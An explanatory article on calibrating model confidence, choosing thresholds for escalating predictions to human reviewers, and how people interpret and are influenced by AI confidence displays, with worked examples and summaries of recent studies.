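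Reviewer errors matter even more when the two kinds of mistake differ in cost. Yu and colleagues study a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon on a given day. In their illustrative costs, a missed warm day costs 100, a false alarm costs 3 and a review costs 1. With a perfect reviewer, a day predicted to be safe should go to review if the chance of an error is above 1%, and a day predicted to be too warm should go if it is above 33%.

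If the reviewer is right 95% of the time, the formula's threshold for safe days barely changes, to 1.2%, but its threshold for warm days rises to 76%. The model calls a day warm only when its forecast is above 50%, so a warm call always has less than a 50% chance of being wrong and should never go to review. Acting on a warm call costs at most 3, whereas a reviewer's mistake in clearing a warm day costs 100.

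Yu and colleagues also prove that escalating a set of cases raises overall accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate on those cases than the model is. In their data the model was right on 93% of the escalated days, so a reviewer who was right on 90% of them would have made the combined system less accurate. An organisation that measures its model's accuracy but not its reviewers' can't tell whether escalation improves its decisions.

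### Too few reviewers

Suppose the help desk receives 100 tickets a day from a calibrated model, and its reviewers are perfect but can check only 30.

| Confidence | Tickets | Loss per ticket from acting | Saving from each review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.70 | 20 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.85 | 30 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.98 | 40 | 0.2 | −0.8 |

With unlimited time, the help desk would review the first three rows. With time for only 30 reviews, it should stop after the second row, as it would if each review had a loss between 1.5 and 3 instead of 1. The limit therefore lowers the threshold to between 0.70 and 0.85. Yu and colleagues prove that each additional review saves no more than the one before it. Here the first ten reviews save 40 in total, the next twenty also save 40, and the thirty after that would save 15.

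The loss from escalating a case also changes during the day as the queue grows. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) gives each waiting case a loss per round, and the loss from escalating a case includes both the review and the extra waiting it causes, including for later cases. Suppose a waiting ticket has a loss of 0.1 per round and reviewers finish one ticket every two rounds on average. A ticket that joins nine others will wait about 20 rounds, which adds about 2 to its loss. The threshold is then about 0.7, compared with close to 0.9 when nobody is waiting. In the paper's simulations, a rule that ignored the queue did as well as one that accounted for it when reviewers always kept up, but much worse when they didn't.

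A busy review desk's threshold may move between 0.7 and 0.9 within an hour, so a cutoff fitted to one cost ratio isn't enough. The model's confidence has to be calibrated over that whole range.

### Cases that people also find hard

So far the reviewer's error rate has been the same for every ticket, but in practice people often find it hardest to judge the cases that models are unsure about. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, had three trained raters judge 2,100 pieces of evidence from students' conversations about mathematics. The raters split two to one on 10% of them. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, had an average confidence of 0.83 on the split decisions and 0.91 on the unanimous ones. Its confidence was also lower on decisions that took the raters longer.

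An average error rate for reviewers can be badly misleading, because a confidence threshold is especially likely to escalate the decisions on which reviewers split. If the majority is taken as correct, one reviewer in three is wrong on every split decision and none is wrong on a unanimous one. A reviewer's average error rate is about 3%, but it is 33% on the split decisions.

| | Clear ticket | Ambiguous ticket |
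|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 85% | 65% |
| Reviewer is right | 98% | 70% |
| Loss from acting | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Loss from review | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| Better action | Review | Act |

The reviewers' average error rate is 16%, which gives a threshold of 0.74. A script with this threshold acts on the clear tickets and reviews the ambiguous ones, but it should do the opposite. Because the clear tickets have the higher confidence, no confidence threshold can do better than treating both kinds alike.

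### Learning to defer

The usual solution to this problem is learning to defer, which *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits to Madras and colleagues (2018). It models the reviewer as well as the classifier, using training cases that each contain the input, the correct answer and the reviewer's decision. The total loss is the classifier's loss on the cases the system keeps, plus the reviewer's loss and a penalty for each review on the cases it passes on. Training adjusts the classifier and the deferral rule together to reduce this total, so the classifier can specialise in cases that the reviewer handles badly.

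This total is hard to minimise because it jumps whenever a case moves from the model to the reviewer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) replaced it with a smooth substitute that treats "defer" as one more class. For each training case, the substitute adds −log q(correct class), and also −log q(defer) if the reviewer was right, where q is the network's output. Suppose that for some type of ticket the best queue is right with probability p and the reviewer is right with probability m. The substitute is smallest when the network gives that queue p/(1 + m) and "defer" m/(1 + m). "Defer" has the larger output exactly when m is larger than p, so the network passes the ticket on exactly when the reviewer is more likely to be right. (A version with costs also takes the price of the review into account.)

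For the ambiguous ticket, the outputs are 0.65/1.7 = 0.38 and 0.70/1.7 = 0.41. A program that used 0.38 as the model's confidence would be badly wrong, because it has to divide 0.38 by 1 − 0.41 to recover 0.65. Verma and Nalisnick (2022) developed a training loss meant to give calibrated probabilities directly.

Learning to defer requires reviewers' decisions on a representative sample of tickets, including easy ones, and the rule may become outdated when the staff change. A company that buys its model can't retrain it, so the deferral rule has to be fitted to a fixed model. Yu and colleagues tried two such adaptations on the river data. Their losses were 1.05 and 1.31 per day, both higher than the loss from a correct review every day, while Chow's rule on the model's own confidence had a loss of 0.42. The adaptations had only 707 training cases and simulated reviewers, so this result is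 weak evidence about learning to defer in general.

The paper's own method, which estimated the chance of an error from six signals, ranked errors slightly better than confidence (an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869), but its cost was 0.57. At a threshold of 1%, a small mistake in the estimated risk sends many extra days to review, and the method sent 44% of days to review, compared with 31% for Chow's rule. A simple threshold on good confidence scores is a strong baseline when reviewers are about equally reliable on every case.

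### Models that decide for themselves when to escalate

In all these rules, a program compares a number with a threshold. Many businesses instead let a language model decide whether to act or ask a person. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested how eight models from four families make that choice. The four main tasks came from records of human decisions: whether a hotel guest will cancel, whether a lender approved a loan, whether raters called a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user preferred.

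A model may rarely escalate because it estimates that its accuracy is high or because it gives little weight to errors. The researchers separated these two explanations.

1. The model makes a prediction, with a hint that states how accurate a simple rule is for such cases (for example, that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700).
2. The model sees its own prediction and chooses to act on it or escalate it.
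3. The researchers plot the escalation rate against the stated accuracy and fit a line. The accuracy at which the model escalates half the cases is its implicit threshold.
4. They repeat the test without the hint. If the model now escalates 40% of cases, and its line reaches 40% at a stated accuracy of 85%, then 85% is its estimate of its own accuracy.

A threshold t is right for someone who considers an error 1/(1 − t) times as bad as an escalation. The table lists this ratio beside each threshold that the researchers found.

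| Model | Implicit threshold | Errors-to-escalations ratio it suits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if it was certain to be right. Size and family did not predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but the larger GPT model was much less cautious. The prompts gave no cost information, so none of the thresholds was wrong in itself. But a help desk that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would get a very different escalation policy without intending to.

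The models' estimates of their own accuracy were also poor, and were too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while actual average accuracy was between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its accuracy of 78% because large errors in opposite directions offset each other. Its estimate was up to 38 points too low in some loan conditions and up to 27 points too high in some toxicity conditions. Mixtral 8x7B was very overconfident but still escalated often because its threshold was so high.

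The separation assumes that a model responds to a stated accuracy as it would to its own estimate. If a model discounts the stated accuracy, both numbers shift. The large differences between models would probably remain, but a self-estimate of 80% is less precise than it looks.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

The researchers then treated an error as four times as bad as an escalation, which makes 75% the correct threshold. They counted how often two of the models took the right action.

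| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen unless it could also reason at length. With reasoning alone, Qwen predicted more accurately but escalated less, which cancelled the benefit.

Fine-tuning worked far better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that read the accuracy from the hint, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio and compared the result with 1. The trained model chose correctly almost every time, at cost ratios from 2 to 50 and on the film task, which was not in its training data. But the training had taught it to apply a threshold, not to estimate its own accuracy. Without the hint, it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, did correct arithmetic with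 it, and chose correctly about 84% of the time. At a ratio of 4, where the made-up number matters most, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

### Does a model act on its stated confidence?

Most studies that ask models for a confidence number, which *Act or Escalate?* does not, find that a model's choices can be inconsistent with the number it gives. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of up to 100 for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 10, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 91%. The models kept answering almost everything, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence in the decision.

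Wang and colleagues then ignored the models' own choices and applied the correct threshold to their stated confidence. On a set of extremely hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, this raised the average score of each of the ten models. GPT-5-nano's went from −0.688 to −0.004 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.517 to −0.169. But every score was still below zero, the score a user would get by never accepting an answer, because the threshold could not correct confidence that was far too high.

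The anonymous paper *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* offers an explanation for the gap. It tested models, mostly from 2024, under a scoring rule that deducted a point for a wrong answer and gave nothing for a right one. The models should always have refused, but they did so only 6% to 42% of the time. Only 4 of 100 sampled responses included a calculation of the expected score, compared with 95 of 100 when the question was a pure gamble on which of four boxes held a prize. Splitting the task into separate requests for the answer, the confidence and the decision usually helped. With a penalty of 8, it raised the average score on general-knowledge questions from −0.36 to 0.01.

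The strongest evidence to the contrary comes from Google DeepMind. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured GPT-4o's confidence in 1,000 answers, then asked the same questions with the option to abstain. Confidence predicted abstention far better than question difficulty did, and the model was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence. When they changed the internal activations associated with confidence in Gemma 3, an open model, abstention ranged from 66.5% to 7.0% depending on the direction of the change. So confidence does influence whether these models answer or abstain.

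The confidence threshold at which a model abstains or escalates is unreliable. When researchers told GPT-4o to answer only above a 46% confidence threshold, it still abstained half the time at 80% confidence. Other models deviated in other ways, and Gemma mostly ignored the first wording of the instruction. *Act or Escalate?* similarly found that every model escalated less as its stated accuracy rose, but the cutoffs varied widely.

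Irrelevant material can also move the choice. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models questions that nobody can answer reliably, such as whether a share price would rise. The models could answer with a probability, search for more information or decline. They committed to an answer 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question and 54% of the time when it came with a professional-looking panel of indicators, although the probabilities they gave barely changed. In a further test on market questions, a panel of invented figures had the same effect as a real one. The average hides big differences, since four models never committed under any panel and three always did. (One of the four subjects was rain ten days ahead, where a forecast has some real value, so some of those commitments may have been reasonable.)

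These results favour taking a confidence number from the model and applying the threshold in code, but that approach also has a limit. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that a model's stated confidence predicted whether it would later stand by its answer better than whether the answer was right, with a gap in AUROC of up to 0.26. Probabilities computed from the answer tokens showed little or no such gap and separated right from wrong answers better. A script that applies a threshold to stated confidence therefore still depends partly on the model's willingness to commit, which it was meant to replace. Token probabilities are the better input where they are available.

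### What escalation saved in two workflows

Bachar and colleagues trained a small model to predict a moderation model's errors and used it to choose items for human review. For GPT-4o mini on about 900 judgments of text, they report a cost of $38, compared with $132 for the best simple rule and $127 for accepting every answer. Their formula adds the cost of each error that gets through and subtracts the cost of each error that review catches, so it counts the savings from every caught error twice. We can work out from the published scores how many errors each method caught, then redo the calculation with each review costing 0.64 times as much as an error.

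| Method | Escalated | Errors caught | Errors missed | Cost, in units of one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Gap between the top two probabilities | 331 | 117 | 33 | 33 + 212 = 245 |
| Trained predictor | 148 | 105 | 45 | 45 + 95 = 140 |

The predictor chose well, since 71% of the items it escalated were errors, compared with 35% for the simple rule. But the saving over accepting everything is about 7%, not 70%, and the simple rule is much worse than having no review. A review this expensive pays only if at least 64% of escalated items are errors. The calculation also assumes perfect reviewers, and the saving would vanish if they got 7% of the escalated items wrong. If an error were ten times as bad as a review, the same choices would cost 60 and 66 instead of 150, and even the simple rule would be worth using. (They also tuned the cutoff on the original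 formula, which favours escalation, so a retuned one might save more.)

The moderation model's flags for inconclusive evidence or policy also help decide what happens next. An item with inconclusive evidence goes to a senior reviewer. If the policy is inconclusive, it should be clarified, because otherwise reviewers will keep receiving cases that the rules don't settle.

In Burleigh's study, a small model scores each piece of student work and outputs a confidence level. If its confidence is below a threshold, a large model from the same company reviews the work. The table uses Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the human majority, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

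| Company | Escalated | Cost per 1,000: cascade, large model only | Kappa: small, cascade, large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7% | $2.27, $9.49 | 0.783, 0.802, 0.819 |
| OpenAI | 47% | $3.54, $6.88 | 0.677, 0.763, 0.770 |
| Google | 13% | $1.09, $5.59 | 0.740, 0.783, 0.810 |

Anthropic's cascade cut the cost by 76% with no statistically clear loss of agreement. OpenAI's small model was underconfident and escalated nearly half of its cases, which removed much of the saving. Google's small model used only three confidence values and rated almost every answer close to 1, and its cascade was clearly worse than the large model alone. Burleigh concludes that the quality of the confidence signal limits what a cascade can achieve. The choice of models also matters, since Claude Haiku alone, at $1.64, agreed with the raters at least as well as the OpenAI cascade, and Google's cascade matched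 Haiku for less money.

The large models were not infallible reviewers either. On the cases that Haiku escalated, the larger Claude model's kappa was only 0.47.

### Confident errors

A confidence threshold can only catch low-confidence errors. If a model is wrong at 0.98 confidence, the script acts without human review, even if the cost of review falls from 1 to 0.5. Such errors are common when the input lacks information the model needs. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) tested language models on clinical questions with missing information. GPT-4o had the highest abstention rate, at 38%, and when models answered wrongly instead of abstaining, they often did so with high confidence. These cases are the most dangerous for a triage service, since a patient whose description omits the key symptom may look routine.

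One partial remedy is to escalate unfamiliar inputs regardless of the model's confidence. Yu and colleagues measure how far each day's weather and river conditions are from the training data, and treat the model's chance of error as at least 50% when the distance is large. This needs no labels, so it works from the first day at a new site. When they moved the model to ten other river stations, the check flagged every case for human review. Reviewing everything had the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations, but only with perfect reviewers and unlimited time. The check also can't detect a misleading input that looks ordinary.

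Human review doesn't reveal confident errors because, as Saketos and colleagues point out, a system learns the right answer only for the cases it escalates. If early luck makes a confidence level look safe, the system stops escalating at that level and never receives the evidence that would correct the mistake. Their algorithm therefore starts by assuming that the model is always wrong, and accepts answers at a given level only after enough reviews have shown that the model is accurate there. This protects against misleading early results, but the method assumes that accuracy at each level never changes. If accuracy falls later, the system can't detect the drop from the cases it accepts, because no one reviews them.

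### Random audits

The remedy is to send a random share of the accepted cases to review as well. Suppose the help desk's script acts on 8,000 tickets a month with an average confidence of 0.97, which implies 240 errors. Of these tickets, 400 come from a newly opened office, where the model is just as confident but gets only 60% right. The script then makes 388 errors, 160 on tickets from the new office and 228 on the rest.

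An audit of a random 5% adds 400 reviews and finds about 19 errors, while the confidences imply 12. About 8 of the 19 come from the new office, which supplies only 20 of the audited tickets, so anyone who reads the errors will notice the pattern. The reviews have a loss of 400, and correcting the errors recovers about 190 of it. Once the help desk knows about the problem, it can review all of the office's tickets, which reduces the monthly loss on them from 1,600 to 400. On the loss table, auditing a ticket with 97% confidence is always a mistake, because the review has a loss of 1 and saves an expected 0.3, so the audit is worthwhile only because of what the help desk learns.

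The audit sample has to be random. If reviewers audit only the accepted tickets with the lowest confidence, they will miss any group of tickets that the model gets wrong with high confidence. A help desk that also wants to recalibrate the model should count each audited ticket 20 times and each escalated ticket once, since it reviews 5% of the accepted tickets and all of the escalated ones. Without these weights, escalated tickets would be overrepresented in the data. A second person can check some of the reviewers' decisions to estimate their error rate, which the escalation threshold also depends on.

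Audits often miss rare errors. If one accepted ticket in 1,000 hides a security incident, 400 audits will probably find none, and about 3,000 audits are needed for a 95% chance of finding one. For errors that are rare and very harmful, the help desk needs a rule that doesn't depend on confidence, such as sending every ticket that mentions a stolen laptop to a person.

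## People who read a model's confidence

Calibration protects users who choose the best action given the forecast. Human reviewers usually combine the model's confidence with their own judgment instead, and often give it too little or too much weight. Showing them calibrated confidence can therefore lead to worse decisions than showing them a distorted version.

### Exaggerated advice

Suppose a help desk agent discounts the model's confidence by taking the square root of its odds. A confidence of 96% means odds of 24 to 1, which this agent treats as 4.9 to 1, or 83%. With losses of 10 for an error and 1 for a review, the agent reviews the ticket, although accepting the model's prediction would have an expected loss of 0.4. If the display squared the odds first, it would show 99.8%. The agent would discount that to 96% and correctly accept the prediction.

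In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) looked for a way of distorting a model's confidence that would help real people. Participants named the period of a painting or the city in a photograph, spotted sarcasm in online comments, or guessed whether a person had a high income. They marked their answer and confidence on a slider, saw advice on the same slider, and could then change their response. The advice was the average answer of earlier participants, used in place of a model's output, and it was roughly calibrated (ECE 0.074). Participants changed their responses only about half the time.

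| Task | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after advice | Accuracy of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 75.5% | 90.1% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 76.1% | 78.1% |
| Income | 70.1% | 73.6% | 78.1% |

The advice helped participants on every task, but they would have done even better by copying it. The researchers used these records to choose a distortion.

1. They trained one small neural network to predict whether a person would change a response after seeing the advice, and another to predict by how much.
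2. They considered distortions that multiply the logarithm of the advice's odds by one constant and add another. Squaring the odds is an example, with constants of 2 and 0. These distortions never change which answer the advice favours.
3. They chose the constants that led to the best final answers according to the two networks.

The chosen distortion exaggerated the advice, so that even nearly undecided advice appeared fairly confident. When new American participants saw either the original or the exaggerated advice at random, the exaggerated version improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. With British participants, it raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on paintings and 1.7 on cities. Across both countries, the improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

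These tasks favour exaggeration in two ways. The advice was more accurate than the participants on all four tasks, so almost anything that made people follow it more would have helped. Participants also scored by getting answers right, so the action threshold was 0.5, and the distortion does no harm to someone who takes the number literally because it never moves advice across that threshold. At the help desk, the threshold is 0.9. A display that squares the odds shows 94% for a ticket whose true chance is 80%, and an agent who trusts that number will act, with an expected loss of 2, instead of reviewing, with a loss of 1.

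The study also can't show what happens once users learn of the distortion, because the researchers gave participants no feedback on individual questions and assumed their habits stayed fixed. The discounting agent might learn that the display squares the odds, convert 99.8% back to 96%, and then discount that to 83% as before, or it might stop trusting the display altogether. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their advice can mislead users and don't recommend the method for practical use.

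### A sensible reader can miss the best rule

Even a person who weighs a model's calibrated confidence rationally, rather than underweighting it, can be unable to use it well. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove this in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* for a choice between two actions by someone who has their own confidence before seeing the model's. They assume that a rational person follows a monotone rule, under which a rise in either confidence never makes the person less willing to act. They show that in some cases every monotone rule does worse than the best rule, even though the model is perfectly calibrated and the person's confidence rises with the true rate.

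In this help-desk example, each row covers 100 tickets. The agent reads each ticket and either doubts the model's pick or is sure it is right.

| Agent | Model's confidence | Picks that are right | Loss per ticket from acting | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 0.60 | 50% | 5 | Review |
| Doubtful | 0.88 | 96% | 0.4 | Act |
| Sure | 0.60 | 70% | 3 | Review |
| Sure | 0.88 | 80% | 2 | Review |

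The model is calibrated, since 60% of the picks are right at 0.60 and 88% at 0.88. The agent's confidence is slightly informative, with 75% of picks right when the agent is sure and 73% when doubtful. The best rule acts only on the second row, where the model's confidence is 0.88 and the agent is doubtful, for a total loss of 340. But an agent who acts there would surely also act at 0.88 when sure, which raises the loss to 440. The best monotone rule is to review everything, for a loss of 400, so the model doesn't help the agent.

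Such a pattern could arise if the wording of some tickets misleads both the agent and the model. The model is calibrated when averaged over the agent's two levels of confidence, but not at either level. The theorem holds even if the model's confidence is the true probability given everything the model can observe, because the person may know something the model can't observe.

To rule this out, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez require the model's confidence and the agent's to be aligned. If both are at least as high in one group of cases as in another, the outcome must be at least as likely in the first group. The example violates this by 0.16, because the success rate falls from 96% to 80% when the agent goes from doubtful to sure at the same model confidence. Under perfect alignment, some monotone rule is optimal. If no violation exceeds α, some monotone rule comes within α × (g₁ + 1.5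 × g₀) of the best loss, where g₁ is how much acting lowers the loss when the pick is right and g₀ is how much reviewing lowers it when the pick is wrong. At the help desk this limit is 0.16 × (1 + 13.5) = 2.3 per ticket, and the actual shortfall is 0.15.

One remedy is to calibrate the model separately for each level of the person's confidence, a form of multicalibration. The display would show 0.50 or 0.96 when the agent is doubtful, and 0.70 or 0.80 when the agent is sure. An agent who acts when the display shows more than 0.9 then follows the best rule. The help desk has to ask for the agent's confidence before showing the model's, and it needs enough labelled tickets for each level.

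### Testing alignment on people

In data from four earlier tasks, people who received advice ranked cases better than the advice alone did on only one task, the one with the fewest violations of alignment. The tasks also differed in other ways, so Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, ran an experiment with 703 participants. In each of 24 rounds, a participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. The participant then saw an AI's probability that the card was red and could change the guess.

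The AI was calibrated by construction. For each probability it gave, half of the piles had a somewhat higher share of red cards and half had a somewhat lower share. The researchers controlled alignment by choosing which cards to show. In the misaligned group, they showed too many red cards from piles with a lower share of red than the AI's probability, and too few from piles with a higher share. The largest violation of alignment was 0.20 in this group, 0.06 in a group that saw a fair sample, and 0.10 in a group whose cards were biased the other way.

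Participants in the two better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to correct a first guess that was not the best one. The theorem probably doesn't explain this large effect, because the best monotone rule was almost as accurate in the misaligned group as in the others. A more likely reason is that the biased cards pulled first guesses towards the AI's figure, so wrong guesses conflicted with it less often.

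A fourth group provides a cleaner test of realignment because it saw the same kind of cards as the misaligned group, and only the AI's confidence figure changed. The researchers recalibrated that figure for each level of participants' confidence, using data from 302 of the 703 participants. The largest violation fell from 0.20 to 0.12, and participants ended on the best guess about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for this gain was strong when the first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong. The researchers expect that better data or finer bins might increase this small gain.

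Alignment may also affect how quickly people can learn a good rule. An agent with four levels of confidence who sees the model's confidence in whole percentages faces about 400 combinations, and might have to learn the right action for each. With perfect alignment, the agent needs to learn only four cutoffs, one for each level. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) prove that worst-case total regret over T decisions is of order √(400T) without alignment and at most of order √(4T log T) with it. Ignoring constants, that is roughly 630 compared with 170 for 1,000 decisions.

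The learner in these results is an algorithm that finds out the right answer after every case. A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic and later receives the laboratory culture results gets this kind of feedback, but many users never do. In tests on data from two human studies, an algorithm that assumed perfect alignment could still learn faster when alignment was only approximate. These tests don't establish whether people would learn faster too.

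### Confidence that rubs off

So far the person's own confidence has been a fixed input, but the model's confidence can change it. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people judged from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each judged 40 profiles alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence was 80.4%. Without its help, participants were right about 64% of the time.

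While people worked with the AI, their average confidence in their own judgments moved towards the AI's, whether it had started higher or lower. Much of the shift remained when they worked alone again. It made no clear difference whether the AI gave advice, shared the decision with the participant, or decided while the participant watched. Immediate feedback on whether answers were right weakened the effect, and with feedback the final stage was no longer clearly different from the first.

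The shift worsened most participants' calibration because their accuracy didn't rise with their confidence. During the joint stage, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving closer to its confidence made them more overconfident. Before they met the AI, more accurate participants were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but this link disappeared in the later stages. In the groups that went with whichever of the person and the AI was more confident, participants with worse calibration had less accurate joint decisions (a correlation of −0.43).

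No group worked alone throughout, so the experiment can't fully separate the AI's influence from the effect of 80 rounds of practice. But accuracy stayed the same across the stages, which counts against a learning effect.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (November 2026) supplies the missing comparison between displays. Its 300 novices judged the probability that a white blood cell in an image was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 images with feedback on the right answers, and then 100 with the predictions of an image classifier that was 94% accurate. Finally they judged new images alone. A hundred people saw each of three displays:

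- the classifier's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy because the classifier had learned from human probability judgments
- recalibrated probabilities, which were close to 0 or 1 for more than 80% of the images
- only the predicted class, without a probability

Of the three displays, only the cautious one improved people's later calibration. In that group, the average squared gap between stated probabilities and observed rates fell from 0.063 to 0.041. If we ignore a small general bias, the fitted curves imply that cells this group called 90% likely to be blasts were blasts about 65% of the time beforehand and about 77% afterwards.

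The novices were right on about 70% of the images, so they should have been much less certain than a classifier with 94% accuracy. The recalibrated classifier's confidence matched its own accuracy but was too high for them to copy. Accuracy rose by about 3 or 4 percentage points in all three groups, with no clear difference between them. People who saw the cautious display learned to be less certain in general, but did not learn which cells were difficult.

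The study tested one task in a single session, which took most people under an hour, so it can't show whether the improvement lasts. The best distortion also seems to depend on the purpose, since exaggerating the model's confidence helped people decide while they could see its advice, and understating it helped them judge without the advice. A hospital that wants its staff to use a classifier well and also keep their own skills would have to choose between the two distortions.

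### Words instead of percentages

Chatbots usually express confidence in words, or leave readers to infer it from the tone of an explanation. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave 301 people answers and explanations from three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o mini) and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models' token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78. The judgments of people who read the ordinary explanations had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, and these readers generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

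The overestimate may be smaller in normal use. The researchers picked questions spread across the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. People used to better performance would tend to guess too high. The choice of questions less easily explains the low AUROC, which means that the text carried little of the information in the probabilities.

In a second experiment, the explanations began with a phrase such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and varied in length. People's confidence followed the phrase, as it should, but it also rose with length, even though long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.54, compared with 0.57 for the phrase and answer alone).

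The researchers then kept only the responses in which the phrase happened to match the model's confidence. In this subset, people were better calibrated and better at spotting errors, but their own answers were no more accurate. They had agreed with the model in 82% of their answers. When they chose something else, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A warning that an answer is doubtful helps only if the reader has a better option. These participants had to pick an answer, whereas a help desk agent could send the ticket to a specialist.

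A phrase has no fixed probability, so any standard for good wording has to refer to readers. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a language model as linguistically calibrated for a reader if the forecasts the reader makes after reading its text are calibrated. If a model writes "probably" beside claims that are right 70% of the time, it is calibrated for readers who take "probably" to mean 70% but not for those who take it to mean 50%. The definition comes in several strengths, including confidence calibration and distribution calibration, and each gives the reader the corresponding guarantee about decisions.

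They trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, to meet this standard in two stages.

1. For each topic, they sampled many paragraphs from the model. Another language model merged them into one paragraph that stated each claim with a confidence based on how many samples contained it. They trained the model to write such paragraphs.
2. A simulated reader then read each new paragraph and gave probabilities for the answers to a related question. The model's reward was a proper score, the log loss of those probabilities with its sign reversed.

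Readers' forecasts had much lower ECE with the trained model than with versions trained only to be factual, and accuracy was similar or better. This held for both human and simulated readers. With simulated readers, it also held for science questions and biographies that were not part of the training. Readers' ECE was about as low as with GPT-4, which got far more facts right, so a less accurate model can still express well-calibrated confidence.

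The readers were told to ignore what they already knew about the answer, so the experiment tested whether text can convey calibrated confidence to someone who relies on it entirely. It did not test how a reader with a different opinion, such as a doctor, would combine that opinion with the text.

### The true number or a tuned one

The best argument for tuning a display to its readers is that people misread probabilities in predictable ways, so showing them correct probabilities may lead to worse decisions. But this assumes that the vendor knows who the readers are. If half of a help desk's agents discount the model's odds and half take them literally, squaring the displayed odds corrects for the first half but leads the others to act on every ticket with a true chance above 75%, instead of 90%. Readers' habits also change with feedback and experience, and the same confidence may be used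 in a routing script or a budget. A calibrated number stays correct in all these cases, without the adjustments that a distorted one needs whenever its readers change.

Hiding a distortion is also dishonest. An agent who sees 94% and acts on it has relied on a figure that the vendor knew was false, and may have to answer for the error. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* similarly argues that the calibrated probability should remain available and that any altered signal should be disclosed and serve a stated purpose, such as training, although its own results favour the miscalibrated display.

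Some forms of tuning don't require showing a false number. Recalibrating for each level of the agent's own confidence gives a probability that is true of a narrower group of tickets. Choosing words by how readers understand them communicates the probability accurately. Feedback on outcomes can protect people's confidence in their own judgment, and asking for that judgment before showing the model's keeps it available as separate evidence. A help desk that knows its losses could also show the recommended action beside the probability, so that agents don't have to work out a threshold, but none of these experiments tested that.

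Systems should therefore show a calibrated probability by default, and exaggerate or understate it only where readers know this is happening. The evidence for stronger measures comes mostly from online volunteers doing small tasks for modest pay, often with advice that was more accurate than they were. Experienced reviewers may know more than the model about some cases, and a display that persuades them to agree with it could then make their decisions worse. An organisation can test this by randomly assigning displays to its own staff and comparing the losses from their final decisions, rather than the calibration of the displayed numbers.
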